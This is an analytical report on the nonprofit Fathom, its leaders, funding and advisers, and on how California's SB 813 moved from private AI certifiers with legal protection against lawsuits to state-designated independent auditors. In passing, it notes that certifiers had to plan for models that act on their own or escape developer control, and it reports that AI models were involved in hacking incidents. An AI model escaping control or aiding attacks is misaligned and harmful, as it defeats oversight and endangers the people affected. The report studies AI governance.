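# Fathom, Andrew Freedman and the private-regulator model behind California's SB 813

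## Fathom and Andrew Freedman: leaders, money and meetings

Fathom, a San Francisco nonprofit launched in July 2024, works on how societies should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Its main proposal is that expert private bodies, which government approves and oversees, should check the safety of AI systems. In Fathom's *Approach*, a statement of its aims, governments set the outcomes they want on matters such as safety and privacy, and a marketplace of accredited evaluators verifies whether AI products meet them. A product that passes gains an advantage over competitors and some help in court if someone sues over it.

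Private governance means rules and checks that non-government bodies set and run, with or without state oversight. Fathom favors a form called the regulatory market, in which companies buy oversight from one of several competing, government-licensed private regulators. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder and chief executive, is the proposal's most visible advocate. He is a lawyer who coordinated Colorado's introduction of legal marijuana sales.

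The proposal became law in California as Senate Bill 813 (SB 813). State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025, and Fathom sponsored it. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organization that proposes or promotes it, and its author is the legislator who carries it. A committee held the bill in May 2025, and it was revived in January 2026. The Legislature passed it on August 30, 2026, and Fathom described the vote as overwhelming in its announcement that month. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

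SB 813 had three quite different texts. The 2025 bill, in place from March to May of that year, would have let the state's Attorney General designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), private bodies that could certify AI models and applications. Developers with a certificate would have gained protection from some lawsuits. The commission version, in place from January to August 2026, centered on a new state commission for AI standards and safety. The enacted law requires an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), the name that replaced MROs in 2026. It includes neither the commission nor the protection from lawsuits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also lists a state registry for AI auditors among the measures Newsom signed.

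### Who runs Fathom

Freedman, Blake Pierson and Bri Treece are co-founders of Fathom. Pierson was the first of them to appear as chief executive. Freedman was chief strategy officer, and still held that title in July 2025 when he discussed the bill on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law (Frazier, Wagner and Freedman, 2025). Fathom's staffing announcement of October 21, 2025 still listed Pierson as chief executive. By June 2026, Fathom's team page listed Freedman as chief executive and Treece as president, and no longer listed Pierson. Fathom does not appear to have announced the change of chief executive or given a reason for it.

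Treece came from the part of the field most concerned with catastrophic risk. According to FAR.AI's profile *Bri Treece*, she was chief operating officer of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and founded its Action Fund, which connects technical experts with government leaders. She is also a director of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization.

After Harvard Law School, Freedman became chief of staff to Joe Garcia, then Colorado's lieutenant governor. In that job he set up an Office of Early Childhood and won a $45 million federal education grant, according to *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025), a podcast notice from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Colorado voters had legalized recreational marijuana in 2012, and in 2014 Governor John Hickenlooper appointed Freedman to coordinate the state's response, the first post of its kind in the country.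 Hickenlooper closed the marijuana coordination office at the end of 2016 on the grounds that the framework was in place.

In an interview the following year, Westword's *Andrew Freedman on Legalization and His Time as Colorado's Marijuana Czar*, Freedman argued for making rules openly, with everyone they affect. He gave the example of cannabis edibles. Early customers ate too much of them, and the state had to change its rules after manufacturers had spent millions of dollars on equipment, which they then had to destroy and replace. Freedman thought the companies tolerated this because they had been involved from the start. He said that governments in a new field are guessing, and that they should admit it and change course when the data show they were wrong. He also regretted how little data Colorado had at the outset. Without a baseline for driving while high, the state could not tell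 whether legalization had made the problem worse.

Eight years later, in a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution titled *Private Governance*, he applied the same example to AI. He said that nobody had foreseen the trouble with edibles, that a system able to revise its rules had coped with it, and that AI would be far harder to predict. Guardrails that look sensible now, he said, might make no sense in six months. He proposed putting independent experts in charge and letting them keep deciding what good practice is.

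Colorado is good evidence for rules that can change quickly, but weaker evidence for handing those rules to private bodies, because public agencies made the changes. In 2017, Freedman gave much of the credit to a governor who took responsibility for the system and to department heads who worked together. He also warned that an industry gains lobbying power and expertise as it grows, and that rules get harder to change once companies have invested in a particular way of doing things. Both warnings apply to AI, whose largest developers started out with plenty of capital and expertise. Being able to change rules quickly also makes it easier to loosen them.

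The consulting firm Freedman started in 2017 advised governments and refused to work for licensed marijuana businesses, a policy that he said had cost it about $2.5 million in contracts. But in March 2021 he launched the Coalition for Cannabis Policy, Education and Regulation, whose backers included the tobacco company Altria and the brewer Molson Coors. Boulder Weekly's *Getting legalization 'right'* reported that these companies' money would pay for the coalition's research as well as its advocacy. Freedman argued that national companies with an interest in a future federal market had been missing from the conversation. Erik Altieri, who ran the marijuana users' lobby NORML, did not object to their presence as such, but advised readers to take anything the coalition published with a "heavy dose of salt and skepticism."

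### Where the money comes from

On its home page, Fathom describes itself as a charity funded by philanthropists and rules out donations from corporations, including "frontier labs" (the companies that build the most advanced AI models) and the big technology firms. It also refuses money from foreign entities associated with what it calls countries of concern.

Fathom has considerable funding for a new organization. In its July 2024 launch announcement, it said it had $25 million in backing. Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, an entry in a database of nonprofits' tax filings, lists revenue of $12.1 million for 2024, almost all of it from contributions, and spending of $5.8 million. Fathom had therefore recorded less than half of the announced sum as revenue by the end of 2024, and the rest may have been pledged for later years.

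The donors' identities are not public. Neither Fathom's home page nor the database entry names any, and US law does not require a public charity to reveal its donors' names in the public copy of its tax return. Fathom's refusal of corporate money, as worded, does not cover individuals who made their fortunes at AI companies or who hold shares in them, and such a donor could have a large stake in how the state treats AI developers. The available records contain no sign that such a person funds Fathom, but they don't rule it out.

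This matters more for Fathom than it would for most charities, because independence is central to what it promotes. After AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were involved in hacking incidents in the summer of 2026, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in Fortune that AI labs should not grade their own homework, and that the public cannot know what a company chooses not to tell it. Readers who want to know whether Fathom's donors have an interest in SB 813 are in much the same position. Keeping donors private is common and lawful, and it doesn't prove a conflict of interest. But Fathom could settle the question by publishing the names of its largest donors, which it has so far not done, asking people to trust its word instead.

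It is also unclear whether Fathom's refusal of corporate donations covers its advocacy arm, Meridian Governance, Inc., because the policy appears under a description of Fathom alone. The tax filing assigns lobbying to Meridian, a separate entity, and reports that none took place in 2024. Meridian is a 501(c)(6) organization, the tax category for trade associations and business leagues, which can lobby much more freely than charities and are commonly funded by companies. Congress.wiki, which compiles disclosure filings, lists $20,000 of federal lobbying on AI governance for a California client called Fathom. This is probably the same organization, although the entry describes it as a technology company.

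Fathom also makes grants. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists eight, totaling about $1.56 million. (It dates them to 2025, but the three largest match, to the dollar, grants that Cause IQ takes from the 2024 filing.) The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace received $1 million for its AI program, and the Aspen Institute received $300,000 for its digital policy work. Two of the $50,000 grants went to institutions with close ties to Fathom's advisers. One went to the Foundation for American Innovation, whose executive director, Zach Graves, and senior fellow Dean Ball both appear as affiliate members on Fathom's team page. The other went to a Harvard laboratory on democracy that a third affiliate, Danielle Allen, directs. These are modest amounts for such institutions, and funders often support people whose work they admire. But a legislator weighing the support of experts around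 Fathom might want to know that some of them work for organizations it has funded.

### Advisers and meetings

Freedman openly says he borrowed the central idea. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Fathom's early polling and interviews showed wide agreement that AI needed governing, but also doubts about leaving that to either top-down regulation or the labs. Fathom then found that Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, had been working on regulatory markets for years, and that Ball, a writer on technology policy, was thinking about related ideas.

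Both joined Fathom. Ball was one of the first fellows in a program that Fathom announced in January 2025, and was assigned to develop frameworks for private governance. He soon left for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He had rejoined Fathom by October 2025. Hadfield had become a senior adviser by then, and has since joined a group of AI experts in California, an appointment that Fathom includes in its news.

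The October 2025 hires more than doubled Fathom's staff and drew on both parties. Shana Mansbach, who took over communications, had worked for Nancy Pelosi and Kamala Harris, and Max Docksey, a new adviser, had held senior posts at the Republican National Committee. In October 2026 Fathom announced an Executive Council of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts, which it presented as bipartisan. Ties to both parties are useful to Fathom because it wants to pass similar bills in Republican and Democratic states.

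Fathom's affiliate members also include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Kay Firth-Butterfield, who both signed the open letter Fathom published in April 2025 urging California's legislators to support the bill. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) named Bengio and another computer scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, first among the signatories. The team page gives no dates for the affiliations, so it is unclear whether Bengio and Firth-Butterfield were already affiliated with Fathom when they signed.

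People who promote the market for private regulators have ties to organizations that might sell services in it. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, named FAR.AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as the sort of group he would like to see with real authority under the scheme. Treece sits on FAR.AI's board of directors or holds an equivalent post there, and METR's profile *Dean Ball* lists Ball as an adviser. Few people understand AI testing, so some overlap is probably unavoidable.

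Fathom's main gathering is the Ashby Workshops, which brought 180 leaders from government, business, universities and civil society to Middleburg, Virginia, in January 2025. In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Freedman credits the participants with two points that shaped the 2025 bill. They worried that governance debates focused too much on what current models can do, so any rule written for those models would soon be out of date. They also thought regulators would need room to make mistakes and correct them. Fathom took both as reasons for private regulators that can revise their methods without waiting for a legislature. But a public agency with broad rule-making powers could also meet both concerns, and Freedman's account does not explain why they favor private regulators.

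In a *Scaling Laws* conversation recorded at the 2026 workshops, Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) discussed the model's weak points, including the fear of a "race to the bottom" among regulators competing for clients and the limits of non-binding rules when the danger is a catastrophe. Fathom also held a workshop in Paris in February 2026 and has run a role-play exercise with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining AI models. The same February, Freedman was in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit, where he spoke to an Indian business channel about the market for AI trust, according to Fathom's list of news and events. In Washington, Fathom has briefed congressional staff and, according to its *Congressional Briefing*, is bringing together companies that use AI and firms that could test it. The companies that use AI are potential customers for verification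 and could create demand for it even where no law does.

### What the polls show

Fathom has relied on opinion research since its launch, and has used one set of figures to justify its whole approach. According to Freedman, 65% of voters would trust a public-private coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop proper guardrails for AI, while 50% would trust the companies themselves and 45% the federal government. He cites two Fathom reports, from July and September 2024, but doesn't give the sample size or the exact wording of the questions.

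Fathom commissioned this polling and went on to sponsor a bill that rests on its conclusion, so those details matter. A more basic problem is that the coalition in the question has AI companies as members, while the private regulators in SB 813 are supposed to be independent of the companies they check and to compete with one another for their business. Someone could trust such a coalition without trusting those regulators. The three figures also add up to well over 100%, so respondents could evidently trust more than one body, and the figures don't show which they would choose if they could pick only one.

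Fathom's later survey work is less convenient for it. On its home page, Fathom claims that more than 75% of Americans support "reasonable guardrails" on AI, a phrase few people would reject. But Axios, in a summary displayed on Fathom's site, reported that another Fathom national survey found Americans want stronger oversight, are torn over how far regulation should go, and resist the main trade-offs involved.

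## Legal protection in exchange for certification

Under the 2025 bill's main trade-off, a developer could submit its AI system to a private certifier and meet a higher standard of care than the law demands. In return, people injured by the system would find it harder to win a lawsuit. Fathom developed this arrangement from two academic proposals and some history, and several later objections concern the changes it made.

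### Where the idea came from

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, sketched a regulatory market for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (2023), their fuller version, starts from two problems. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. But if they leave the work to industry standards bodies, people who don't answer to voters decide questions of value, such as what counts as unfair discrimination by a hiring system.

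Hadfield and Clark propose that government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field must then buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, because one that misses the government's target risks its license. In their example of biological weapons, government would set a date by which developers of the most advanced models had to hire a licensed "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. An expert panel would license only teams whose tests justified high confidence that a model would not help non-state groups make such weapons, and would clarify that standard as experience accumulated.

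In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) kept the competing licensed regulators but made joining voluntary. To give companies a reason to join, he proposed protection under tort law, the body of law that lets injured people sue for compensation. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its model.

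Ball defends this by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone, noting that someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a world of apes where one finds a spring whose water confers human intelligence and sells it, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers do. He objects to courts making the rules, too. He argues that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived, and that about half of what defendants paid would go to lawyers and administration.

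The comparison with the phone company is weak in one respect: a phone company has little say over what its callers do, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and, if it runs the model itself, watch for misuse. Ball lists both among the safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. That seems to me a reason to keep some liability with the developer, even if juries are a poor way to set the details.

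The protection Ball proposed would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its model. He left self-driving cars out of the scheme. He also offered a weaker version, in which a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. He thought some companies might decline to join under that version.

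Fathom's version of a regulatory market offers protection from lawsuits as an incentive to take part, because participation is voluntary. The market that Hadfield and Clark designed does not include this protection. Freedman describes regulatory markets as compulsory and Fathom's version as optional, but does not explain the change.

Freedman supports his own case for private governance with older examples. Before the 1880s, North American towns set their clocks by the sun, which produced at least 144 local times, missed trains and collisions. In 1883 the railroad companies agreed on time zones among themselves, and the federal government wrote them into law only 35 years later. Since 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community of network designers, operators and researchers, has developed many of the internet's technical standards by what it calls "rough consensus and running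 code." Freedman concludes that private governance in new industries leads to the best decisions about good practice.

His examples of the railroads and the Task Force are good evidence that private experts can write workable technical rules, but they don't explain why a company would accept rules that cost it more than they return. A railroad that ignored the common time would have disrupted its own connections, and a manufacturer that ignored the internet's protocols would have cut off its own customers. But a company that cuts corners on safety saves money, and strangers may bear the harm.

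Fathom chose tort law, which several of its advisers recommended as a starting point. Freedman gives two reasons. Tort law exists in every state, so a standard of care defined in one state would help shape the standard elsewhere. It also covers physical injury and property damage, which he counts among the most significant near-term concerns about AI, though he admits that tort law matches those concerns only roughly. In a news story on the California Senate's *In The News* page, he said that other states could take up the bill and create a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal."

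Freedman presents this as working within existing law until people understand AI better. But the first version of the bill was less cautious, because it would have overridden ordinary negligence law for any certified system.

### How a developer would have used the 2025 bill

Developers did not have to take part. Those that did could apply to any MRO that the Attorney General had designated, including one that specialized in their part of the market. In his announcement on the California Senate website, McNerney described the MROs' standards as voluntary and promised that they would be public.

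According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's April 29 hearing, the MRO would then audit the developer's work to verify "heightened care" and good practice before and after release. Each MRO would need a plan for cyberattacks, manipulative persuasion, models that act on their own or escape their developer's control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would also need a way to make developers disclose the risks they had found, their incidents and what they had done about them. Outside security firms could do some of the testing.

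A developer that passed would receive a certificate for a particular model or application. The March text was unclear about whether the certificate covered the product or the company, and McNerney agreed in April to specify the product. Each MRO would have to state how long a certificate lasted and how large an update would require a new one. The update threshold mattered because, as Ball notes, developers adjust their models almost weekly.

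If the product later injured someone, the developer would present the certificate in court. The protection applied only if the product was certified at the time of the injury. A developer whose product stopped meeting the standards faced decertification and would lose protection for later injuries. A developer could also leave voluntarily. In its response to Governor Newsom's working group on AI, Fathom pointed out that a developer who found one MRO's standards burdensome could switch to a competitor. Fathom saw this as pressure on certifiers to leave room for innovation, but it could also lead them to lower their standards.

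### One death under four rules

The certificate's value depended on the rule a court would apply to it, and that rule changed three times. The Judiciary Committee illustrated the stakes with a hypothetical case. A developer gets its self-driving software certified and sells it to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family sues both companies.

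Under ordinary negligence law, people and companies must pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The family has to prove that failure. Its case against the fleet company is strong because the company knew about the problems. Its case against the developer would need evidence of careless design or testing, or of a failure to warn. The developer could offer its certificate as evidence of care, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it.

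The March 2025 bill made certification an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves it, even when the plaintiff has proved everything else. Both companies would win by showing that the software was certified on the day of the death. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, and the fleet company, however reckless, did not intend to kill anyone. As the committee read the bill, the family could not recover from either company, and the only penalty would be that the MRO could lose its designation.

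The bill's March text offered much broader protection than its sources had described. Ball's proposal excluded self-driving cars and withheld protection from reckless developers. Fathom's response to the working group described a defense for certified developers against negligence claims, but the March text protected any potential defendant against any claim for personal injury or property damage.

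In April, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A court accepts such a presumption as true until the other side brings evidence against it. The presumption protected only developers, so the fleet company would again be subject to ordinary negligence law and would probably lose. The developer would benefit from the presumption, but the family could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, such as test results showing that the developer knew of the fault.

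The presumption might have changed few cases. Someone who sues for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and under the bill's wording the same evidence could defeat the presumption. It would have helped a developer most when the plaintiff couldn't get the internal records they needed. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption might encourage extra claims and more complex proceedings, at about $10,500 for each eight-hour day in court.

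A January 2026 version of the bill removed the presumption and replaced the MROs with a state commission. In the digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the presumption last appears as part of the text that this version removed. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill under its new commission title on January 27.

The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains a much milder rule. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." Either company in the example could bring such an audit to court, as could the family, and the jury would weigh it with the other evidence, including the faults that the fleet company ignored. The rule concerns whether an audit took place and does not mention its result, so an audit that had flagged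 the fault might hurt the defendants more than it helped them.

### Would protection make developers careless?

The Judiciary Committee's main objection was that certification would weaken companies' incentive to look for problems. The risk of having to pay for harm gives a company a financial reason to keep looking, but a certificate that blocks lawsuits leaves it little reason to do more than the certifier requires. The committee thought the effect would be worse for companies that use AI systems, because no one could show that a company had caused harm on purpose if it had avoided learning about a product's dangers.

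Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defense was unnecessary and unfair. It said a company could already tell a court that it had followed an MRO's standards if they were good, and that injured people should not lose their claims because of poor ones. The lawyers have an interest in lawsuits, but their argument holds up regardless. Fathom's case for expert standards does not answer it, because a court can benefit from an expert standard without having to treat compliance as decisive.

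A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), TechEquity and the Children's Advocacy Institute gave the example of an armed drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. The coalition said the developer would escape liability if the drone's AI was certified, even if the MRO had already begun to withdraw the certificate. It wanted lawmakers to remove the shield and regulate AI developers directly, as they do the makers of other dangerous products. The coalition was closer than Fathom to Hadfield and Clark on whether regulation should be compulsory, although it also objected to giving public authority to private bodies.

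Fathom replied that lawsuits are a slow and haphazard way to make rules. They come after the harm and leave judges and juries to work out what careful AI development looks like. An MRO's experts could define it in advance, and developers would accept stricter standards in return for what Freedman calls "legal clarity." Fathom added that companies in regulated industries had asked for clear rules on liability before they adopted AI more widely.

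Fathom's *The Merits of SB 813*, the open letter of April 2025, called the bill's framework "novel and promising." Fathom named Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation among the signers. They signed while the affirmative defense was still in the bill. A similar letter of support, which the Judiciary Committee quoted, predicted that the bill would give AI companies an incentive to meet state-of-the-art requirements for identifying and reducing risks. Hinton's and Bengio's support shows that people who take the dangers of AI very seriously thought the model was worth trying. It is weaker evidence of how companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit, because that question is more about law and economics than computer science.

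Freedman wants experts to keep revising the standards, and on The Cognitive Revolution he and Hadfield discussed how competition among certifiers might produce a "race to the top." Rising standards would partly address the committee's worry about box-ticking, since a developer could not pass once and then relax. But they would not help the pedestrian's family, because the fleet company was careless after certification and outside the certifier's view.

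It is hard to judge whether legal protection would have drawn developers in. In the news story that quoted Freedman, Ball said the industry could most easily unite behind a federal standard that shielded developers from most liability. Yet the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 813 in April 2025, when the bill offered developers close to full immunity. The Chamber of Commerce wanted to know what "heightened care" and "significant harm" meant, and TechNet preferred established international standards bodies. Trade groups speak for many members, and a few leading developers might have joined regardless. But the groups' opposition suggests that immunity did not outweigh uncertainty about the standards.

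The critics' case was very strong against the March version but much weaker after the presumption replaced the defense. It does not apply to the enacted law, under which a careless company remains liable whatever its auditors found. The final rule is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do. In April 2025, the Judiciary Committee had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward for certification, and the enacted law relies largely on that incentive. Fathom's argument for expert standards still stands, but its claim that legal protection would persuade developers to seek certification was never tested.

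### The opposite worry

Industry's objection changed after the shield was removed. In a letter to McNerney on August 25, 2026, the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that even the mild rule on evidence could make voluntary audits compulsory in practice. If a court must treat an audit as relevant, a company without one may look careless, so companies will buy audits to protect themselves. The Alliance asked for a clause stating that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* had similarly warned that certifiers meant to be voluntary under the 2025 bill could acquire coercive power, citing FINRA, the private body that oversees US stockbrokers, which grew out of voluntary associations.

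The enacted law partly addresses the Alliance's concerns. Companies do not have to hire an IVO, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. But the law has no matching protection for a company that skips the audit altogether. Companies therefore still face some pressure to be audited, though it is probably modest, because a plaintiff's lawyer could always have asked why a company turned down an available safety check. This pressure is also a much weaker version of the incentive Fathom originally wanted.

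The Alliance's complaint about the word "identified" is harder to dismiss. The evidence rule applies to audits that follow a standard identified under the law, but the law does not specify who identifies a standard or how, or how a court should decide which standard fits the system in the case. The rule also does not require a designated IVO to have carried out the audit. Until the Government Operations Agency or the courts settle these points, companies can't be sure which audits will count under the rule, and developers won't have the legal clarity that Freedman promised them.

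## Who approves and pays the private checkers

An audit is useful to a court or a customer only if the auditor is competent and doesn't need to please the company it audits. The 2025 bill and the enacted law both rely on the state to choose such auditors, but give it different powers. The table draws on the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 bill and on GovBuddy's copy of the enacted text.

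| | 2025 bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Attorney General, who had to designate at least one MRO | The Government Operations Agency, which must have its criteria and procedures ready by January 1, 2028 |
| What an applicant submits | A plan for auditing developers, reducing specific dangers, protecting whistleblowers and dealing with products that fall short after certification | Its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims |
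| Who writes the safety standards | Each MRO, under its own plan | Each IVO proposes its own methods; the agency and its working groups identify existing standards |
| Who pays | Developers, as the MROs' clients | The company under assessment may pay market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result |
| How a designation ends | It expired after three years. The Attorney General could revoke it earlier for a misleading plan, systematic failure to follow the plan, lost independence, obsolete methods or significant harm from a certified product | The agency must write procedures that consider departures from standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, doubtful conduct and lapses in cybersecurity. The law sets no expiry date |

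### From self-audit to state criteria

Under the 2025 bill, the Attorney General could accept or reject an MRO's plan but could not change it. If a plan was strong on cyberattacks but weak on biological weapons, the state could not fix the weak part itself. The CITED coalition also noted that the bill appeared to require at least one designation, so the Attorney General might have had to approve an applicant even if none was good enough.

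There is a case for keeping officials away from technical methods, and *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, Fathom's 2025 policy paper, describes the ideal checker as independent of government as well as industry. But the bill was also lax about independence from industry. It told the Attorney General to consider this independence but set no threshold for it. The scheme's supporters say that AI companies should not evaluate themselves, yet the bill oddly let each MRO audit itself. Every year the MRO would examine its own board, resources, funding and representation of civil society, and report its findings.

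McNerney agreed in April 2025 to amendments that would have fixed much of this. The Attorney General would have set baseline requirements for the plans and written rules on conflicts of interest, including a rule that MROs disclose their directors, donors and income from certification. The Attorney General could also have charged fees to cover the cost of supervision.

The enacted law drops the self-audit. When judging an applicant, the agency must consider whether the applicant's operations or management depend on the company being assessed, and whether the applicant can reach conclusions free of that company's control. The agency must also review its criteria regularly, which gives it the flexibility that Fathom wanted for private experts.

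After designating an IVO, though, the agency isn't required to learn much about its work. Each IVO must report annually on its standards and methods, on changes to its application, and on changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it explains why and keeps the originals for five years. It doesn't have to report how many companies it assessed or how many fell short. The 2025 bill would have required more, including combined figures on certifications and on whether safety measures were adequate. Under the enacted law, the state could know how an IVO tests but not whether it ever finds problems, unless the agency adds its own reporting rules.

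### Whether the state can judge them

Several groups told the Judiciary Committee in 2025 that the Attorney General's office lacked the staff and technical knowledge to assess MRO plans. The California Chamber of Commerce said a body with technical expertise should do it. The 2026 version of the bill proposed a state commission instead. The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

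The Government Operations Agency is a somewhat better fit than the Attorney General because it contains the state's Department of Technology. But the enacted law appropriates no money for the work, so the agency will have to draw on outsiders. The law requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The working groups largely address a 2025 complaint from the industry groups TechNet and the Chamber that MROs would shut out people with experience building AI systems. TechNet feared an "overly academic" approach that emphasized public disclosures and neglected companies' internal testing. The complaint was reasonable, since the engineers who build a system often know best where it fails. But those engineers will help shape the criteria for organizations that may assess their employers, and the law does not limit their share of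 the seats. Including engineers from rival companies makes it harder for one company to tilt the criteria in its favor, though it gives less protection against criteria that are too easy on all the companies.

In August 2026, the Business Software Alliance complained that almost anyone might qualify as an IVO. The bill did not require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation from a recognized body or independently validated methods. The Alliance warned that courts and customers would trust a state designation anyway. It preferred international standards and companies' assessments of their own systems.

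This is a serious gap in the law, although the agency can fill it. The statute lists the minimum that the agency must consider, and the agency may demand more. It must also align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. A strict experience requirement would shrink the pool of auditors, because few organizations have much experience. In a letter about a related bill, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent." The Alliance's members include EY, a large accounting firm that could meet a general auditing requirement more easily than a small research nonprofit. Independent validation of an applicant's methods seems the most useful of the Alliance's proposals, since it tests whether an auditor can find faults, regardless of how long the auditor has been in business.

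### Fathom as a possible certifier

In 2025 Fathom told the Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify as MROs. The CITED coalition was unsure whether any organization except Fathom could qualify. As the bill's sponsor, Fathom may therefore have had a stake in how the state would choose MROs and in how little power the Attorney General would have over their plans. This doesn't show that Fathom designed those provisions for its own benefit, and the April amendments would have tightened them.

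Fathom does not appear to have said since then whether it will apply. The enacted law makes an application less likely, because an IVO must be an AI auditor and Fathom describes its work as bringing people together and designing policy. To qualify, it would have to start auditing or change how it operates. It would also have to report funding changes relevant to its independence, which could be awkward because it does not name its donors.

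Fathom has closer ties to other potential applicants. The *Partnerships* page on its website lists Transluce, the auditing firms Eticas and BABL AI, and AVERI, which promotes outside audits of the most powerful AI systems. Eticas also registered support for SB 813 in 2026. Fathom's advice on how strict the criteria should be would affect its partners' business, though an organization trying to build a market will naturally work with the firms that might supply it. Fathom could remove at least the question about itself by stating that it won't apply.

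### Competition for clients

The Judiciary Committee's main objection to private certifiers was that they would compete for clients by making certification easier. One MRO might spend two months testing a model and often refuse a certificate, while another might take a week and rarely refuse. Under the 2025 bill, both certificates would have given a developer the same legal protection, so developers would have had reason to choose the second MRO. The committee added that the only penalty for an MRO, however serious its misconduct, was losing its designation. The CITED coalition thought even that would be hard to impose, because the bill required a "systematic" failure, a material falsehood or a significant harm.

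Nathan Labenz raised the same worry with Hadfield and Freedman on The Cognitive Revolution. Freedman argued that government rules tend to become a minimum that companies hand to their compliance departments. He said companies will start reaching for good practice as a "brass ring" if independent experts define it and companies expect it to apply to everyone. But this argument depends on a common standard, and under the 2025 bill each MRO would have written its own.

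Fathom also expects competition to improve the tests. That could happen if buyers reward strictness, as a hospital might when choosing diagnostic software, or an insurer when pricing a policy. Fathom cites Underwriters Laboratories, the safety company that certified products from lithium batteries to smoke alarms in the twentieth century. It is a useful precedent for private testing, but a smoke alarm has a narrow job, and another laboratory can repeat the test. A hospital would find it much harder to tell whether an AI auditor had been thorough.

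As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark proposed that private regulators must meet a measurable government target to keep their licenses. Neither the 2025 bill nor the enacted law kept this requirement. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026) still includes outcome-based standards in the model, but the 2025 bill required only "acceptable mitigation of risk," and the enacted law sets no safety outcome.

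As a rough substitute, the 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General revoke an MRO's designation after a product it certified caused significant harm. This would have given the MRO some reason to care about what happened after it was paid. The enacted law does not list harm as a ground for revocation. But a lenient audit now does less damage, because it no longer blocks a victim's lawsuit.

### The Gujarat experiment

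Good evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year.

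The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

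The researchers took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half of them to a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plants.
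- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians' more closely.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. The result held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

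The new system benefited the public as well as making the paperwork more accurate. The plants' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

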